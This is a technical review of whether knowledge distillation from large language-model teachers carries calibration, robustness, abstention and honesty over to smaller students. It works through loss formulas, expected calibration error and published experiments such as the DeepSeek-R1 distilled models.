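# Whether distillation from large teachers transfers robustness and calibration to small students

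## What distillation copies, and what robustness, calibration and honesty mean

Knowledge distillation trains a small machine-learning model, called the student, to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. Developers usually do this because a large model needs a lot of hardware for every answer, and a student that does nearly as well on a fraction of that hardware is useful even if it is worse in some respects. For language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, developers tend to report the student's benchmark score beside the teacher's. A student with a good score might still fail the same problem if someone changes the numbers in it, give wrong answers with great confidence, or answer questions that it has no means of answering.

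Developers usually make a student language model by taking a model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on material from the teacher. The model before this further training is the starting model, and it matters here because a student's faults may have existed before distillation.

### The signal from the teacher

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its standard form, for networks that sort inputs into classes. Such a network computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each class and turns the logits into probabilities:

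$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and raising it flattens the probabilities. If a teacher gives three classes the logits 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006 at $T=1$, and about 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19 at $T=5$. The order stays the same, but the two wrong classes now have enough probability to affect the student's training. This is useful because their probabilities contain information about which classes are similar. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" gives the example of an image of a BMW, which has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a chance many times larger than that of being mistaken for a carrot.

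The student trains on two terms at once:

$$L = (1-w)\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + w\,H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, $y$ is the correct label, and $H(a,b) = -\sum_i a_i \log b_i$ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when $b$ equals $a$. The first term trains the student to match the teacher at the raised temperature, and the second trains it to predict the correct label at temperature 1. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients of the first term, which shrink as $1/T^2$. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a small $w$. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

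On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network trained without regularisation made 146, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. When every 3 was removed from the training material for this smaller "student" network, it made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Raising its bias towards the answer "3", by an amount tuned on the test set, cut the errors to 109, with 14 on threes. The student had therefore learned from the large "teacher" network to recognise a digit it had never seen, but its bias towards that answer was far too low. This suggests that distillation can transfer an ability without the right degree of confidence.

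In a language model the classes are all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the choice recurs at every position in the text. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, set out the main training signals side by side. In full-distribution distillation, the student learns the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, on a fixed set of texts:

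$$L_{\text{full}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{data}}\big[D_{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)(y|x)\big]$$

The divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's, averaged over the tokens of $y$. It differs from the cross-entropy above only by a term that does not depend on the student. In answer-only distillation, the student is trained on the teacher's output text $y_T$ without the teacher's probabilities. The loss is $-\log p_S(y_T|x)$, the same as for human-written text. Trace distillation uses the same loss on text that includes the teacher's written reasoning.

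On-policy distillation changes who writes. The student produces its own text, and the teacher's probabilities on that text become the target:

$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}\big[D_{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)(y|x)\big]$$

On-policy training is used because a student trained only on fixed texts meets unfamiliar input as soon as it makes a mistake, and one early error can spoil the rest of its output. Agarwal and colleagues distilled a model of about 3 billion parameters into students of 77 to 800 million. On-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as the older methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. The researchers also warn that the usual form of the divergence pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, and that a student too small to do so may give weight to tokens to which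 the teacher assigns low probability. This can produce hallucination (false or unsupported statements presented as fact). The reverse form, $D_{KL}(p_S \| p_T)$, avoids some of this but produces less varied text.

The signals a developer can use for distillation depend on access to the teacher. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes white-box distillation, which uses the teacher's token probabilities or internal states, from black-box distillation, where the teacher sits behind an API and returns only text. The standard black-box method is answer-only distillation. Ordinary on-policy distillation isn't possible in this setting because, as *SODA* (2026) points out, it requires scoring the student's text with the teacher's logits. One substitute trains a discriminator to make the student's outputs match the teacher's more closely, and *SODA* contrasts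 the teacher's answers with a single fixed snapshot of the student's. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a setting in which the current student writes a group of answers and gets feedback on them based on the teacher's text. These methods all recover some guidance on the student's own errors, but none gives the student the teacher's actual uncertainty about the next token.

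### How DeepSeek made the R1-distilled models

The best-known students distilled from a reasoning model learned from text alone, although the company that trained them also owned the teacher. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, is a large model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It went through reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers, that makes a model write long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek released six smaller models with it, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company made them.

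The training set contained 804,745 examples, about three quarters of them mathematics and code. For the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each problem and kept only the correct ones. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. The other 200,000 or so, which covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, were produced largely with the data and methods used for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek then fine-tuned each student on all the examples with supervised learning, making two to three passes. It did not add reinforcement learning afterwards, though it expected that doing so would raise the scores.

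| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
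| *DeepSeek-R1* | | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, MATH-500 is a broader set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level science questions. The gains were uneven, since the smallest student beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME by 28.9 to 9.3 but lost to it on GPQA by 33.8 to 49.9.

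Some details of the recipe matter when using these models as test cases. The reasoning traces came from a checkpoint partway through R1's training, so the teacher was similar but not identical to the released R1. The two smallest Qwen students started from models specialised in mathematics, and the 70B student started from a model already trained to follow instructions. The filter kept only traces with correct answers, so a problem that the teacher solved in three attempts out of ten appears in the data as three successes and no failures. The filter would also almost certainly have removed any admission of ignorance.

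### Robustness, calibration, abstention and honesty

A model is robust if it still behaves correctly when someone alters the input in a way that should not prevent it from doing the task. In mathematics, researchers usually test this by rewording a benchmark problem, changing its numbers or conditions, or adding an irrelevant sentence. Some changes alter the right answer, so a robust model must solve the new problem rather than repeat the familiar solution. The size of a drop in accuracy depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy. A teacher that falls from 90% to 81% loses nine points and a student that falls from 60% to 54% loses six, but both lose a tenth of their original accuracy.

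Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In the terms of *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), a network outputs a prediction $\hat Y$ with a confidence $\hat P$, and perfect calibration means that among predictions made with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct:

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p$$

Real data are finite, so researchers sort the answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence and compare averages. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) writes as

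$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $B_m$ is a bin, $n$ the total number of answers, and acc and conf the average accuracy and confidence within the bin.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, a gap of 0.15. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 22 (55%) right, a gap of 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$. The model is overconfident in both groups, by an average of 11 percentage points.

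ECE depends on the number of bins, a weakness that *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) notes. Suppose 30 of the 40 less confident answers had been right, or 75%. The model would then be overconfident by 0.15 in one group and underconfident by 0.15 in the other, for an ECE of 0.15. With all 100 answers in a single bin, the average confidence would be 0.78 and the accuracy 0.75, for an ECE of 0.03. Two studies that use different bins can therefore report different ECEs for the same model. A model can also have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 67% of the time and reports 67% confidence on every answer has an ECE of zero.

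The confidence in these sums can come from the probabilities the model gives to its answer tokens, or from its stated confidence, which is a number or phrase it writes out. These two measures can disagree.

Abstention is declining to answer when the question cannot be answered or the model does not know. A developer can produce it by setting a confidence threshold. If the model in the example declined everything below 80% confidence, it would withhold its 40 less certain answers, avoiding 18 errors but losing 22 correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. A count of refusals is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the refused questions were answerable. A model can also have well-calibrated token probabilities and still never write "I don't know", so abstention needs a separate test.

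Here, honesty means admitting ignorance and not making claims without grounds. It concerns the model's output and doesn't depend on a theory of machine belief. A model that gives a date or reference unsupported by its training or prompt has failed on honesty, whereas one that makes an arithmetic error while working through a problem has only made a mistake.

### What a matching score leaves open

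Two models can each get 67 of 100 questions right while one has an ECE of 0.11 and the other of zero. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, a position paper, builds a general argument on this kind of gap. Let $m$ be the headline metric, $T$ the teacher, $S$ the student and $c_i$ some other property that matters in use, such as calibration. Wang's complaint is that evaluations of distillation lean on a tacit inference, which he calls the retention assumption:

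$$m(S) \approx m(T) \;\Rightarrow\; c_i(S) \approx c_i(T)$$

Nothing in logic licenses the arrow. Training constrains only the signals the student learns from, on the inputs it trains on, and anything outside those may drift. Wang defines the loss that the score does not show as

$$\Delta_c(T,S;\mathcal{D}_c) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_c}\big[d_c\big(\phi_c(T,x),\, \phi_c(S,x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_c$ is a set of inputs on which property $c$ matters, $\phi_c$ is an observable proxy for the property, and $d_c$ measures how far the teacher and student differ on $\phi_c$. For calibration, $\phi_c$ could be the confidence each model gives and $\mathcal{D}_c$ a set of ambiguous or unfamiliar questions. A student can match the teacher on $m$ even when $\Delta_c$ is large.

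Anyone using the formula must make three choices that it doesn't specify. It also measures how far the student differs from the teacher but not in which direction, so a student that has become better calibrated than an overconfident teacher also has a positive $\Delta_c$. Wang accepts this and asks authors to separate harmful losses from intended corrections. Because the formula averages over single inputs while ECE is computed over a whole set of answers, a study of calibration will more often just compare the two models' ECE.

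The paper's empirical support is weaker than its logical argument. Wang finds that distillation papers by default report the main score, often with model size, speed or training cost, and that calibration, robustness and abstention appear mostly in specialised studies, such as one on code models that keep their accuracy but diverge from the teacher on rewritten programs. His evidence is a checklist of 50 works, which he says is not a systematic meta-analysis. Several of the 50 are not distillation studies (one proposes documentation for datasets), so the list cannot show how often distillation papers report these properties. The pattern fits the R1 family. DeepSeek tested R1 itself on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and it answered 30.1% correctly. For the students, *DeepSeek-R1* reports results only on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks.

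Some of the objections Wang considers are fair. Distillation was always meant to lose something, and the main score may be enough for a narrow, low-stakes task. Many comparisons are impossible when the teacher is available only through an API, though one can still sample it repeatedly and see how often its answers agree and how often it declines to answer. Wang sets no thresholds but proposes a short "Distillation Loss Statement" in which authors name the properties that matter for the intended use, say what they measured and did not measure, and explain why the remaining losses are acceptable.

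### Four models to compare

Wang's formula compares two models, which is enough to show that they differ. Showing that distillation caused the difference requires measuring four models: the teacher, the student, the starting model, and a model of the student's size trained without the teacher.

If a student has an ECE of 0.11 and nobody has measured the teacher, the student may have copied the teacher's overconfidence, or the teacher may be well calibrated and its calibration did not transfer. If nobody has measured the student's starting model, we can't tell whether distillation caused the error. The student may have been just as badly calibrated before distillation, or worse, in which case distillation helped. Using the wrong starting model also confuses the result. For example, comparing the R1-distilled Qwen-7B with a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size mixes the effect of distillation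 with the difference between a mathematics model and a general-purpose one.

The fourth model separates the effect of the teacher from the effects of small size and of reasoning training. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter student that fails on perturbed problems more often than R1 may be doing so only because of its size. Developers have run this comparison for accuracy. DeepSeek trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without any teacher text. The resulting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, while the distilled student of the same size scored 72.6% and 62.1%. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports average scores of 58.45 for Qwen2.5-32B-Zero and 71.55 for the distilled student. It also cites a similar test by Mistral on a 24-billion-parameter model, in which the distilled version led by only 60.71 to 58.91.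 The teacher's contribution evidently varies a good deal between set-ups.

Even this control is imperfect, because the model without a teacher learned by reinforcement and the student by imitation. A difference between them could come from the source of the training signal, the method, or both. *DeepSeek-R1* also lists released weights only for R1, R1-Zero and the six students, not for Qwen2.5-32B-Zero. Outside researchers therefore have to find or train a substitute to test whether imitating the teacher, rather than size or reasoning training, changed the 32B student's calibration.

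## Learning from the teacher's full probabilities or only from its answers

A teacher's probabilities show how unsure it is about the next token, which a single token of its output does not. This difference can determine whether the student ends up calibrated, though that also depends on how the developer generates the teacher's text and how well calibrated the teacher is.

### A teacher that is 60% sure

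Suppose a calibrated teacher gives three possible next tokens, A, B and C, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Because it is calibrated, A turns out to be right in 60% of contexts like this one, B in 30% and C in 10%. In full-distribution distillation, the student minimises the cross-entropy to those numbers:

$$H(p,q) = -0.6\log q_A - 0.3\log q_B - 0.1\log q_C$$

The gradient of this loss with respect to the student's logit for token $i$ is $q_i - p_i$. Training therefore raises the student's probability for A when it is below 0.6, lowers it when it is above 0.6, and stops changing it once the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student ends with 60% confidence in A and is right 60% of the time.

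A student trained only on the teacher's top token minimises $-\log q_A$ instead. The gradient for A is $q_A - 1$, which is always negative, so every training step raises A's probability. Confidence approaches 100%, but A is still right only 60% of the time, giving an ECE of about 0.40. Both students always choose A, so their accuracy is the same.

Answer-only distillation doesn't have to end this way. If the teacher samples its text from its unaltered probabilities, then across 1,000 such contexts it writes A about 600 times, B about 300 times and C about 100 times. The expected loss over these samples is the same cross-entropy as before:

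$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\log q_y\big] = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i = H(p,q)$$

The student gets the same target with more noise, because the frequencies in the text reflect the teacher's uncertainty. But developers often change those frequencies. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, as in the top-token case above. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so A's probability rises to 0.78.

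Keeping only correct answers has a similar effect. In the 600 contexts where A is right, the teacher writes A 60% of the time, so 360 examples remain. Likewise, 90 remain from the 300 contexts where B is right and 10 from the 100 where C is right. A is the answer in 78% of these 460 examples. The filter also squares the probabilities, because it multiplies the chance that the teacher writes a token by the chance that the token is right, and these are equal for a calibrated teacher.

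| Training signal | Student's probabilities for A, B, C | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 60% | 60% |
| Text sampled without alteration | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 (in expectation) | 60% | 60% |
| Text sampled at temperature 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 78% | 60% |
| Sampled text, correct answers only | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 78% | 60% |
| Top token only | near 1, 0, 0 | near 100% | 60% |

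The filtering calculation assumes a one-token answer, whereas trace distillation filters whole solutions. The result also depends on how many responses the developer keeps. A developer who sampled until every problem had exactly one correct response would recover the 60/30/10 split, because each problem would count once no matter how hard the teacher found it. DeepSeek kept only correct responses to reasoning problems when it made the R1-distilled models, so those students may have learned from similarly distorted data, but the calculation can't show how large the distortion was.

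### Small students pretrained on a teacher's predictions

The clearest test of the example is *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), for which Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple trained hundreds of language models from scratch on English web text. To measure calibration, they grouped predictions into 21 bins by confidence and checked how often each model's most probable next token was correct. Teachers of seven sizes had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.4% and 0.6%. These teachers were trained on ordinary text without distillation, so normal pretraining already produces good next-token calibration, which distillation can only preserve or worsen.

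Busbridge and colleagues trained students with 198 million parameters on about 4 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Students that learned from the teacher's full probabilities were well calibrated against the real text, with small deviations at very low and very high confidence. Students that learned only the teacher's top token were overconfident and had a high ECE. When training was extended to 128 billion tokens, ECE fell for the full-distribution students but rose for the top-token students, because more data brought them closer to a target that puts all the probability on one token.

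The top-token students had learned to predict the teacher's choice, so their confidence matched how often their preferred token was the teacher's top token rather than how often it was right. When measured against the teacher's top token, the full-distribution students looked underconfident. This is expected, because a student that copies a teacher's probability of 0.6 for A is only 60% confident in a token that is the teacher's top token every time.

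Busbridge and colleagues also compared the full-distribution students' confidence with the teacher's. The two matched where the student was confident, but the teacher was more confident where the student was unsure, and this mismatch grew with the size of the teacher. When they sorted the predictions by the teacher's confidence instead, the student had the most trouble matching it where the teacher was most confident. They connect this to the capacity gap, the finding that past some point a stronger teacher can produce a worse student because the student can no longer imitate it.

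A mismatch like this need not make the student miscalibrated. Suppose a large teacher gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1 in 60% of contexts, and gives A 0.3 and B 0.7 in the other 40%. A small student that can't tell the two kinds of context apart can do no better than average them, giving A 0.66 every time. It always picks A and is right 66% of the time, so it is calibrated. The teacher's average confidence and accuracy are both higher, at 82%, because it can tell the contexts apart.

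The same example suggests why the ECE of the top-token students fell as the teachers grew. A student trained only on top tokens would see A in 60% of these contexts and B in 40%. It would settle on 60% confidence but be right 66% of the time, making it slightly underconfident. A small student can't predict every choice of a large teacher, so it is less certain than the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that, in low-confidence bins, top-token students went from overconfident to underconfident relative to the teacher as the teacher grew.

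Temperature and storage choices can also change the signal. Hinton and colleagues recommended raising the temperature during distillation, but Busbridge and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 10 and got the best students at 1, which leaves the teacher's probabilities unaltered, for every model size. Their explanation is that an image usually has one true label, while a sentence has many valid continuations, and the unaltered probabilities already describe that ambiguity. With a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, the full probabilities take about 129 kilobytes for each position in the text, and storing them for the whole training corpus would take about 260 petabytes.

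A developer may therefore keep only the most probable tokens and rescale their probabilities. In the three-token example, dropping C would raise A's probability from 0.60 to 0.67. In the Apple experiments, keeping the top 128 tokens raised the student's loss on real text by 0.11 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms), and keeping the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability raised it by 0.13. Training on the top 128 tokens while giving the real next token 30% of the weight brought the loss back to within 0.01 nats of the full-distribution result.

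These experiments tested the next-token predictions of pretrained models on web text. They show that the mechanism in the example works in real networks, but they don't measure how well calibrated a distilled assistant is when it answers questions. A chat model's further training can change its probabilities, and its answer to a question usually takes many tokens and could be worded in many ways. The confidence that an assistant states in its answer is also a different quantity from the probabilities it assigns to tokens.

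### Training on one response per prompt

Most distillation for chat and question answering uses whole responses, often just one for each prompt. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) tested how this affects the variety of a student's answers. They distilled GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, into ten copies of the smaller DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions. They sampled responses from the teacher and the students, converted each response into a vector that represents its meaning, and measured how much the vectors varied. The students' responses were noticeably less varied than the teacher's.

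Cui and Pei explain that a student trained on one draw from a distribution with several modes learns one mode. This seems to conflict with the calculation above, in which sampled text reflects the full distribution in expectation. The difference probably lies in whether the student pools its examples. A student trained on 1,000 interchangeable contexts has to learn how often each answer occurs, but one trained on a limited set of distinct prompts can fit the single response given for each, and nothing in its training data shows that the teacher might have answered differently.

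Their remedy is to train on several responses to each prompt:

$$L^{(k)} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_S\big(y^{(i)}\,|\,x\big), \qquad y^{(i)} \sim p_T(\cdot\,|\,x)$$

The students' answers had an average similarity to the correct answers of 0.319 with one response, 0.346 with three and 0.353 with five. Similarity here is the cosine between meaning vectors, where 1 would be identical. The match between the teacher's and the student's variability, measured by $R^2$, rose from 0.071 to 0.109 and then 0.138. Another method, which combines teacher and student estimates and gives more weight to the less variable one, reached a similarity of 0.365 and an $R^2$ of 0.152 with five responses. But a model fine-tuned directly, without distillation, had an $R^2$ of 0.151, so even the best method only matched it on this measure.

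The gains are in the expected direction but small, and they come from models much smaller and less capable than current ones. Cui and Pei prove that in linear regression, averaging $k$ noisy teacher responses reduces the variation between separately trained students in proportion to $1/k$. In the language-model experiment, however, that variation stayed about the same, at 0.015 with one response and 0.017 with five.

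Some of their other experiments found no loss of spread. On a set of handwritten digits, students trained only on the teacher's top label had almost the same average entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) as the teacher, and the pattern held on four more classification datasets. This is a weaker counterexample to the three-token case than it seems, because little information is lost by discarding the other probabilities when the teacher is nearly certain about most images. In a second language-model experiment, with 20 students sharing identical teacher outputs and starting weights, the students' responses varied slightly more than the teacher's. The loss from training on single responses evidently depends on the set-up, but the experiments don't establish which parts of the set-up matter.

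### Copying an overconfident teacher

A student that matches its teacher perfectly will also be over- or underconfident wherever the teacher is. The Apple teachers were well calibrated because they had only been pretrained. Shum, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FIRST*, studied teachers fine-tuned on a particular task and found that fine-tuning makes models overconfident in their top token. As in the example, this happens because the usual fine-tuning loss trains the model to give a probability of 1 to the correct token and 0 to every other.

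They compared three ways of training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model: ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers, distillation from a fine-tuned 33-billion-parameter teacher, and distillation from the same teacher after recalibration. To recalibrate the teacher, they chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on held-out questions and applied it to the teacher's probabilities. Both kinds of distillation used only the teacher's five most probable tokens, which on average held over 95% of the probability. The table gives the ECE in percent on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The last two columns are for models trained on general instructions rather than on the task itself.

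| Model | CommonsenseQA | BoolQ | CommonsenseQA, unseen task | OpenBookQA, unseen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 33B | 10.2 | 7.7 | 18.6 | 20.2 |
| Fine-tuned without teacher, 7B | 11.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 21.9 |
| Distilled, 7B | 9.4 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 18.1 |
| Distilled from recalibrated teacher, 7B | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 7.1 |

In Shum and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary distilled student had a lower ECE than both the teacher and the fine-tuned model of its own size in all four columns of results, so distillation helped even with an overconfident teacher. The teacher's miscalibration still limited how well calibrated the student could get, since recalibrating the teacher cut the student's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 9.4 to 2.9. These results support a milder claim than the paper's conclusion that students are likely to inherit a teacher's miscalibration. Better calibration also didn't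 always come with better answers. On the unseen CommonsenseQA task, the distilled student was 43.1% accurate, compared with 48.2% for the fine-tuned model.

How the teacher is recalibrated matters too. Shum and colleagues also tried a form of label smoothing that moves a fixed amount of probability from the top token to the next four. On BoolQ, this gave the student an ECE of 19.0, far worse than with no recalibration, because a fixed amount doesn't adjust for how overconfident the teacher is on each token.

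*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (Brown and Russell, 2026) reports a more extreme case. The teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, had an average confidence of 74.5% and an accuracy of 44.7% on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems with five answer choices. An 86-million-parameter student trained on the teacher's answer probabilities and the correct labels had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy.

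Brown and Russell then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the teacher's internal activations and predicts the answer from them. The probe got 50.3% right with 52% confidence. The researchers took this to mean that the teacher's activations contained better information about the answer than its output did. A student trained on the probe's probabilities had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy:

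| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 |
| Student of the teacher's output | 48% | 26.6% | about 21 |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% | about 2 |
| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6.1 |

The gap between average confidence and average accuracy fell sharply, from 21 points to 6, which fits the view that a student learns its confidence from whatever signal it is trained on. But the probe was trained on correct answers, so part of the signal it gave the student came from the labels rather than the teacher. All the students also did poorly on the task, where random guessing would score 20%. A student trained on labels alone scored 29.3%, so the probe did not improve accuracy. The gap is also a coarse measure of calibration, equivalent to ECE with a single bin.

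A teacher's miscalibration may also reduce the student's accuracy. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) distilled 17 image classifiers into two fixed student designs on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The teacher's calibration error accounted for most of the variation in the students' accuracy, with $R^2$ values of 0.92 and 0.90 for the two designs. The teacher's accuracy predicted it less well, with values of 0.68 and 0.56.

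Their explanation treats an overconfident teacher's probabilities as a mixture, with a share $1-k$ of calibrated probabilities $p_{\text{cal}}$ and a share $k$ of pure certainty about the correct label $y$. If the teacher's signal has weight $\lambda$ in training and the correct label has weight $1-\lambda$, the student's loss becomes

$$L = -(1-\lambda+\lambda k)\sum_i y_i\log q_i \;-\; \lambda(1-k)\sum_i p_{\text{cal},i}\log q_i$$

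With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $k = 0.5$, the label's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.55 and the weight of the calibrated probabilities falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The teacher's overconfidence therefore makes distillation more like ordinary training on labels. The derivation assumes that the teacher is overconfident in the right answer. This is reasonable for images it was trained on, but not for a teacher that is confidently wrong, like the one on the algebra problems.

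Kim and colleagues softened the teachers' probabilities with a temperature, which changes a teacher's confidence but not its accuracy. Students trained with the standard method then gained between 0.13 and 0.99 percentage points of accuracy across six teacher-student pairs of similar design. These gains are modest given how strong the correlation is, so some of the correlation may come from other differences between the 17 teachers. The study measured the effect on the students' accuracy, so it supports the importance of a calibrated teacher but does not show that calibration itself passes to the student.

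### Agreement with the teacher

According to later papers, *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton et al., 2021) found that accurate students often disagree with their teachers, partly because training fails to find a close match, and that closeness to the teacher is related to calibration. Since its publication, researchers have been sceptical that developers can check a student simply by measuring how often it agrees with its teacher.

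Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, studied the question in language models, using Qwen and Llama students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured agreement as the share of questions on which student and teacher gave the same final answer, and fidelity as the overlap in wording between their written reasoning. They calculated the rank correlation of each measure with the students' performance, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and −1 means they are reversed.

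Students that imitated the teacher more closely did not tend to perform better. On six mathematics tests, the correlations between agreement with the teacher and performance ranged from −0.09 to −0.63, and only two (−0.37 and −0.63) were statistically significant. On eight commonsense tests, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none was significant. For fidelity, the correlations on the mathematics tests ranged from −0.25 to 0.01.

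This is weaker evidence against imitation than it seems. Ramesh and colleagues label the quantity "student performance", but when discussing two similar tables they describe it as the improvement from distillation. If that also holds here, the correlations mean that students who agreed more with their teacher did not gain more from distillation, though they may still have been more accurate. The sample also mixes students of very different sizes, and size strongly affected the gains. Distillation improved the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student by 10.4% on mathematics and the 7-billion-parameter one by 0.2%.

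The students did use the teacher's probabilities. When the researchers added random noise to the teacher's logits, a moderate amount lowered scores by a few points, while a large amount cut one small student's mathematics score from 55.87% to 5.85%. They got their best results at a temperature of 2, whereas the Apple team did best at 1. This may be because the teachers in this study had been fine-tuned on the task and were more likely to be overconfident, so softening their probabilities a little helped.

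Agreement with the teacher is a poor test of calibration. The student in the earlier example that couldn't tell two kinds of context apart agreed with its teacher only 60% of the time but was perfectly calibrated. In the three-token case, the student trained on the teacher's top token agreed with the teacher every time and was overconfident by 40 percentage points.

### Smoothed targets and hallucination

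If training on single correct tokens makes models overconfident, it might also make them hallucinate more, since a model that has learned to put all its probability on one continuation may assert things the text doesn't support. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on a general instruction dataset. Some runs used only the dataset's responses, and others also trained the student to match a larger teacher's probabilities, with a weight $\alpha$ on the matching term. The models then summarised news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. One automatic measure, factual consistency, used a separate model to judge whether the article supported the summary. Another, factual rate, used the summarising model's attention patterns to classify stretches of the summary as factual or hallucinated. The table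 compares ordinary fine-tuning with distillation at the largest $\alpha$ tried for each model. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Student (teacher) | Consistency, CNN/Daily Mail | Consistency, XSum | Factual rate, CNN/Daily Mail | Factual rate, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (13B) | 86.3 → 87.7 | 73.8 → 76.2 | 94.8 → 93.9 | 91.2 → 89.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (70B) | 93.5 → 93.8 | 79.2 → 80.9 | 80.7 → 78.0 | 59.1 → 59.6 |
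| Qwen2.5-7B (32B) | 92.3 → 92.5 | 76.0 → 77.6 | 89.5 → 90.2 | 71.6 → 73.6 |

Factual consistency rose in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. On XSum, the gains were somewhat larger than the standard deviation across the ordinary fine-tuning runs, which used different learning rates and batch sizes. On CNN/Daily Mail, the gains for Llama-3.1 and Qwen were smaller than that standard deviation. Factual rate rose in three comparisons and fell in three. Nguyen and colleagues say distillation significantly reduces hallucination, but these results suggest a small improvement in factual consistency and no reliable improvement in factual rate.

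The experiment also does not test the proposed mechanism, because it reports how faithful the summaries were but not how calibrated the models became. Every run kept the ordinary loss on the dataset's own tokens, so the teacher's probabilities softened the single-token targets but did not replace them. The models were also summarizing articles they had been given, so the results do not show whether softer targets would make a distilled model less likely to invent a date or a reference when it answers from memory.

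## Stated confidence after distillation

A language model can also write out its confidence, for example by adding "Confidence: 90%" after an answer. A student trained on such text learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, but even if it does this well, the numbers may not match how often its own answers are correct.

Suppose a teacher answers 100 questions, gets 90 right and writes "90%" after each answer. Its stated confidence is calibrated. A smaller student trained on this text gets 60 right but also writes "90%" after each answer, so its ECE is 0.30. The 90% described the teacher's accuracy, and the training loss doesn't compare it with the student's accuracy.

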